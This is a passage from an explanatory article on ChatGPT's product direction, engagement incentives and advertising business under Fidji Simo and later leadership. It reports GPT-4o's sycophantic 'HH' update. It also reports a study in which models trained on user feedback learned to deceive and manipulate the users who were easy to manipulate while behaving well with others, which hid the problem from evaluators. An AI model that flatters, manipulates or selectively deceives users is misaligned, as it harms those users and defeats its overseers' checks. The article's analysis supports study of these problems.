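| Monthly revenue from feed ads | $1.50 | $1.12 |
| Monthly revenue from intent-based ads | $0.50 | $1.40 |

Her minutes on ChatGPT fall by a quarter, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had not tried to increase them. But almost every day she now brings ChatGPT small decisions she used to make alone, and she may find it hard to go back. The redesign would lose money with feed ads but nearly triple revenue with intent-based ads, provided that buying requests rise in step with days of use. With ads like Google's, OpenAI could therefore keep its promise about minutes at little financial cost while earning more from return visits, which the promise doesn't cover.

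The woman may be better off. OpenAI treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, and they often will be. But people also come back out of habit or dependence, and a count of daily users can't show why they returned.

### Who could hold OpenAI to its principles?

So far OpenAI has mostly monitored itself. In March 2026 it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from the ad test, based on metrics it had collected and judged itself, and prepared to expand the test to other countries.

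Users can leave, but in a survey by the research firm Forrester, cited by Gizmodo, 83% of respondents said they would keep using free ChatGPT with ads. Users would also have to notice a broken promise before they could leave over it.

A false public promise can be expensive, as Meta's penalty in New Mexico shows, so Gizmodo goes too far in arguing that nothing holds OpenAI to its word. But that penalty came about a decade after the Cambridge Analytica leak, and a company is harder to accuse of deception if it announces a change in policy. Simo wrote that OpenAI will "always" offer a way to avoid ads, which commits it for the future. "We never sell your data to advertisers" and "We do not optimize for time spent" are in the present tense. If OpenAI deleted either sentence before starting the practice it rules out, it would have a reasonable defense.

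An outside auditor would need to see the targets OpenAI's managers set, the user feedback that goes into training, and the experiments that decide which version of a feature everyone gets. If OpenAI kept choosing the versions that brought more return visits, the auditor could report that the company was optimizing for engagement even while time spent on ChatGPT fell. Simo's five principles don't provide for such an auditor.

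## What did ChatGPT become under Simo and after her?

In early 2023, more than two years before Simo arrived, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research demonstrations. His account comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

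Turley had worked at Dropbox and Instacart and joined OpenAI three years before Simo. His early use of return visits weakens the argument that Simo's background shaped ChatGPT and fits the argument that incentives did.

### How approval turned into flattery

In April 2025, four months before Simo started, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers built many candidates and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing what the users did. People preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

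The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too quick to prolong conversations and praised users too lavishly. OpenAI released it anyway on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained that the chatbot was absurdly sycophantic, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH.

The cause lay in the training. OpenAI collects users' ratings of answers and turns them into a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A much simplified version of such a score is:

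score = accuracy + w × approval

Here approval is the share of users who prefer an answer, and w is the weight engineers give it. Suppose someone asks about a poor business idea. An honest reply gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.45 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.7 and 0.55. If w is 1, the honest reply scores higher, 1.35 to 1.25. If w is 3, the flattering reply scores higher, 2.35 to 2.25. Users' slight preference for flattery is the same in both cases, but when w is 3, training pushes the model to flatter everyone, including the 45% who prefer the honest reply.

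OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The problem went beyond one update. According to extracts from a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and much of GPT-4o's popularity came from training on those choices. Early versions trained heavily on them were not much better at science or reasoning. Some staff had warned that overusing the method could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on it.

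Two experiments show why it is risky to train models for user approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like chats and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with the rest, so an average over all users could easily hide the problem.

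In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Their stated willingness doesn't show that they would return, but it casts doubt on OpenAI's view that return visits are a sign of usefulness.

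### What the reporting says about usage targets

Hitzig's charge that OpenAI already optimized for engagement closely matches the Times investigation and probably came from it. The investigation documents the release of HH over the tone team's objections and Turley's goal of 5% more daily users. It does not show that OpenAI trained a model directly on usage figures.

This may explain why Newton could write that ChatGPT had not been tuned for engagement. Engineers can train several versions for other purposes and then release the one that brings people back most often. Making that choice over many updates favors habit-forming behavior, even if nobody intends it.

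OpenAI did not deny that it tracked return visits. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, repeated that these visits showed ChatGPT was useful, and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement."

ChatGPT kept flattering users after OpenAI withdrew HH. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which Altman also counted among the "too sycophant-y" ones, and kept it as the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Simo started that month, and the research side had trained the model, so she was not responsible for the flattery or the fix.

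### Simo's first autumn

Simo's early work on mental health and parental controls points away from attention-maximizing design. OpenAI released the controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes one of them, Quiet Hours, which directly limits use by letting parents block access at set times. OpenAI also began searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, and parents could get an alert if their child seemed to be planning either.

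After GPT-5's release, Johannes Heidecke's safety team estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

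OpenAI had been slower to act on a simpler idea, nudging people to take breaks. Its safety researchers had thought of this after the study with MIT linked heavy use to loneliness. Some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI set the idea aside for months, until it learned how badly some users had been affected.

Other decisions that autumn pointed toward more engagement. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange," telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that competition had never been stronger. He announced his target for daily users with that message. The target is the clearest evidence of an engagement goal in Simo's part of the company during her tenure, though the reporting doesn't establish whether she set or approved it.

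Pulse gave subscribers to the expensive Pro plan a reason to open ChatGPT every morning. OpenAI launched it under Simo and dropped it after she went on leave. Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) dates the announcement to June 17. OpenAI told Pulse users that they could still get a daily briefing by asking ChatGPT to schedule one based on their interests, past chats and emails. By late August, free users could have three scheduled tasks running at a time, each no more than once a day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

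A daily briefing is therefore available to far more people than Pulse was. But users now have to ask for it and can choose what it covers, so it is more like a newspaper subscription than a feed.

Sora, the video app OpenAI launched in September 2025, was the company's closest equivalent to Facebook or TikTok. The Decoder describes it as one of the products Altman backed. He also backed the "adult mode" he announced in October, which would have allowed erotic conversations for adults. Neither product fits the claim that Simo, a former Facebook executive, imposed her habits on a reluctant company.

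### The code red

In December 2025 Altman sent staff a "code red" memo about competition from Google. He delayed work on advertising, Pulse, and AI agents for health and shopping so staff could focus on improving ChatGPT, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

Altman's memo also referred to users' preferences as a training signal, even though putting ads on hold looks like a step away from Facebook's model. That kind of signal had made GPT-4o both popular and flattering, according to the Wall Street Journal extracts. Altman was trying to keep users, so OpenAI needed a chatbot people liked, with or without ads. The episode supports the argument from incentives, although the pressure came from a rival rather than from advertisers.

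### The retreats of March 2026

In mid-March 2026 Simo told employees that OpenAI was "orienting aggressively" toward productive uses and pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business customers. On March 24, the company said it would discontinue Sora, six months after the app's launch, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The decision also ended a partnership in which Disney was to license its characters and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI.

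This change of direction points away from attention-maximizing design more clearly than any of her other known decisions, but the motive was largely financial. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) explains that Sora used a lot of computing power, made no profit and created legal risks shortly before a possible stock-market listing.

The cost of computing gives OpenAI a reason not to seek ever more of users' time, which Facebook hardly had. Facebook spends very little to show another post to someone who is already scrolling, while OpenAI pays for computing every time it generates a video or a long answer. It profits from an extra minute of use only if that minute earns more than the computing costs. This reason for restraint will weaken if computing gets cheaper or ads bring in more money.

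OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in the same week, after missing two launch dates. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, gives several reasons. Models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Advisers warned of unhealthy emotional attachments, and some investors saw little profit in return for the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

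OpenAI's well-being advisers had unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The company's age check misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 could have gained access. The feature still had no launch date in September, when the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reviewed its history in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

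Resistance from staff, advisers and investors stopped Altman's plan, which would have deepened some users' attachment to ChatGPT. Investors' interests happened to match users' in this case, but they may not when engagement is more profitable and less embarrassing.

### ChatGPT under Brockman

Brockman's product organization continued in the direction Simo had set in March. In June OpenAI was planning to turn ChatGPT into a "super app" with coding tools and agents, its largest overhaul yet, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Declares Chat Dead in Shift to Super App* (2026). By late August, paying users could have ChatGPT respond to a new email, and it could carry out tasks on some websites that require a login. In the release notes, OpenAI invites people to hand over a task and "step away while it keeps working."

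That comes close to the promise in Simo's essay to give people back their time. It also gives ChatGPT access to a user's email and accounts, which makes switching to a competitor more inconvenient.

OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers on August 18, 2026. It tightened the limits on dangerous and sexual content, guided students toward solutions instead of supplying them, and could not suggest that it had personal feelings for the user. Elgan argues that this proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. The claim that OpenAI can switch them off is fair, but the claim about profit is a guess about motive, since many adults had complained that GPT-5 was too cold and would object to a chatbot built for 13-year-olds.

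After extensive testing, Common Sense Media called the teen version of ChatGPT an unacceptable risk and said it had failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

### The advertising business

OpenAI began its ad test while Simo was in charge and expanded it quickly after her leave began.

| 2026 | Expansion | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
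| February 9 | Test begins in the US, for adults on the Free and Go plans | |
| March 26 | OpenAI announces pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand | |
| May 7 | OpenAI announces pilots in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea | |
| August 31 | Advertisers can buy directly in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa | $1 billion a year |
| Autumn | 26 more countries | More than 100,000 advertisers |
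| Early December | | $3 billion a year |

The early dates come from OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) and the August figure from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000, a fivefold increase in a few months. It gives a total of 83 countries, but adding the 26 new countries to the 63 it lists before the expansion makes 89, the figure in other coverage.

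The dollar amounts are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the rate was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) compares this with the roughly $35 billion OpenAI projects for all of 2026. The run rates equal 6% to 9% of that projection, but the ad business's true share for the year is probably lower because it started in February.

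Simo's prediction that ads would remain a minority of revenue has easily held so far. At $3 billion, ChatGPT's ads would bring in about 1.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The pressure that Hitzig expects from a large advertising business has had little time to build.

ChatGPT's ads first appeared below answers. In October, OpenAI introduced visual ads that run while ChatGPT generates an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes the format as advertising in the processing time between prompts. Any wait for an image could include an ad, whether or not the user is shopping, which moves ChatGPT a little closer to feed advertising.

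OpenAI chooses which ads to show using the current conversation, past chats and the user's past reactions to ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model works out what a person wants over several turns, and that advertisers compete in an auction. This is still largely intent-based advertising, as Simo promised. But while a search engine can work from a single query, a longer conversation with ChatGPT gives OpenAI more information about what to sell, so some of the incentive to keep people talking returns.

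### Do the January principles still hold?

- Mission alignment: ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users in late 2025 to 1.2 billion in October 2026. Usage was growing before the ads, so this doesn't show how much access they have paid for.
- Answer independence: OpenAI selects ads in a system separate from the one that writes answers, as set out in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). If the ad system fails, the answer still arrives. This supports the promise but leaves open the NYU center's worry about training.
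- Conversation privacy: In February advertisers received only totals, such as views and clicks. In October OpenAI expanded its partnerships for attribution, which means tracing a sale back to an ad. That usually requires matching data about people who saw an ad with data about people who bought something. It need not expose conversations, but this principle now needs the closest outside checking.
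- Choice and control: The February terms kept the controls Simo had promised. But free users who refuse ads get fewer daily messages, so people who can't pay give up some access to avoid them.
- Long-term value: Simo's sentence about not optimizing for time spent is missing from the February post, although the post goes through the same five principles. Under this heading OpenAI wrote instead about ads helping people discover products. It did not withdraw the promise, and the post refers readers to the earlier principles.

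No published evidence shows OpenAI breaking any of the five. Most of what supports them is the company's own description of its systems.

Users would be poor judges of whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use chatbots whose answers contained no ads, labeled ads or unlabeled ads. Participants had trouble spotting the ads and rated the answers with unlabeled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. OpenAI's promise to label ads and keep them separate from answers protects people from this kind of advertising. The experiment also suggests that OpenAI's measures of user trust would not fall if hidden bias entered the answers.

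Neither this experiment nor the two on approval measures ChatGPT's own ad system. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) does study that system, with a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. To test whether advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, researchers would need to ask it the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts advertising and count how often it recommends that brand.
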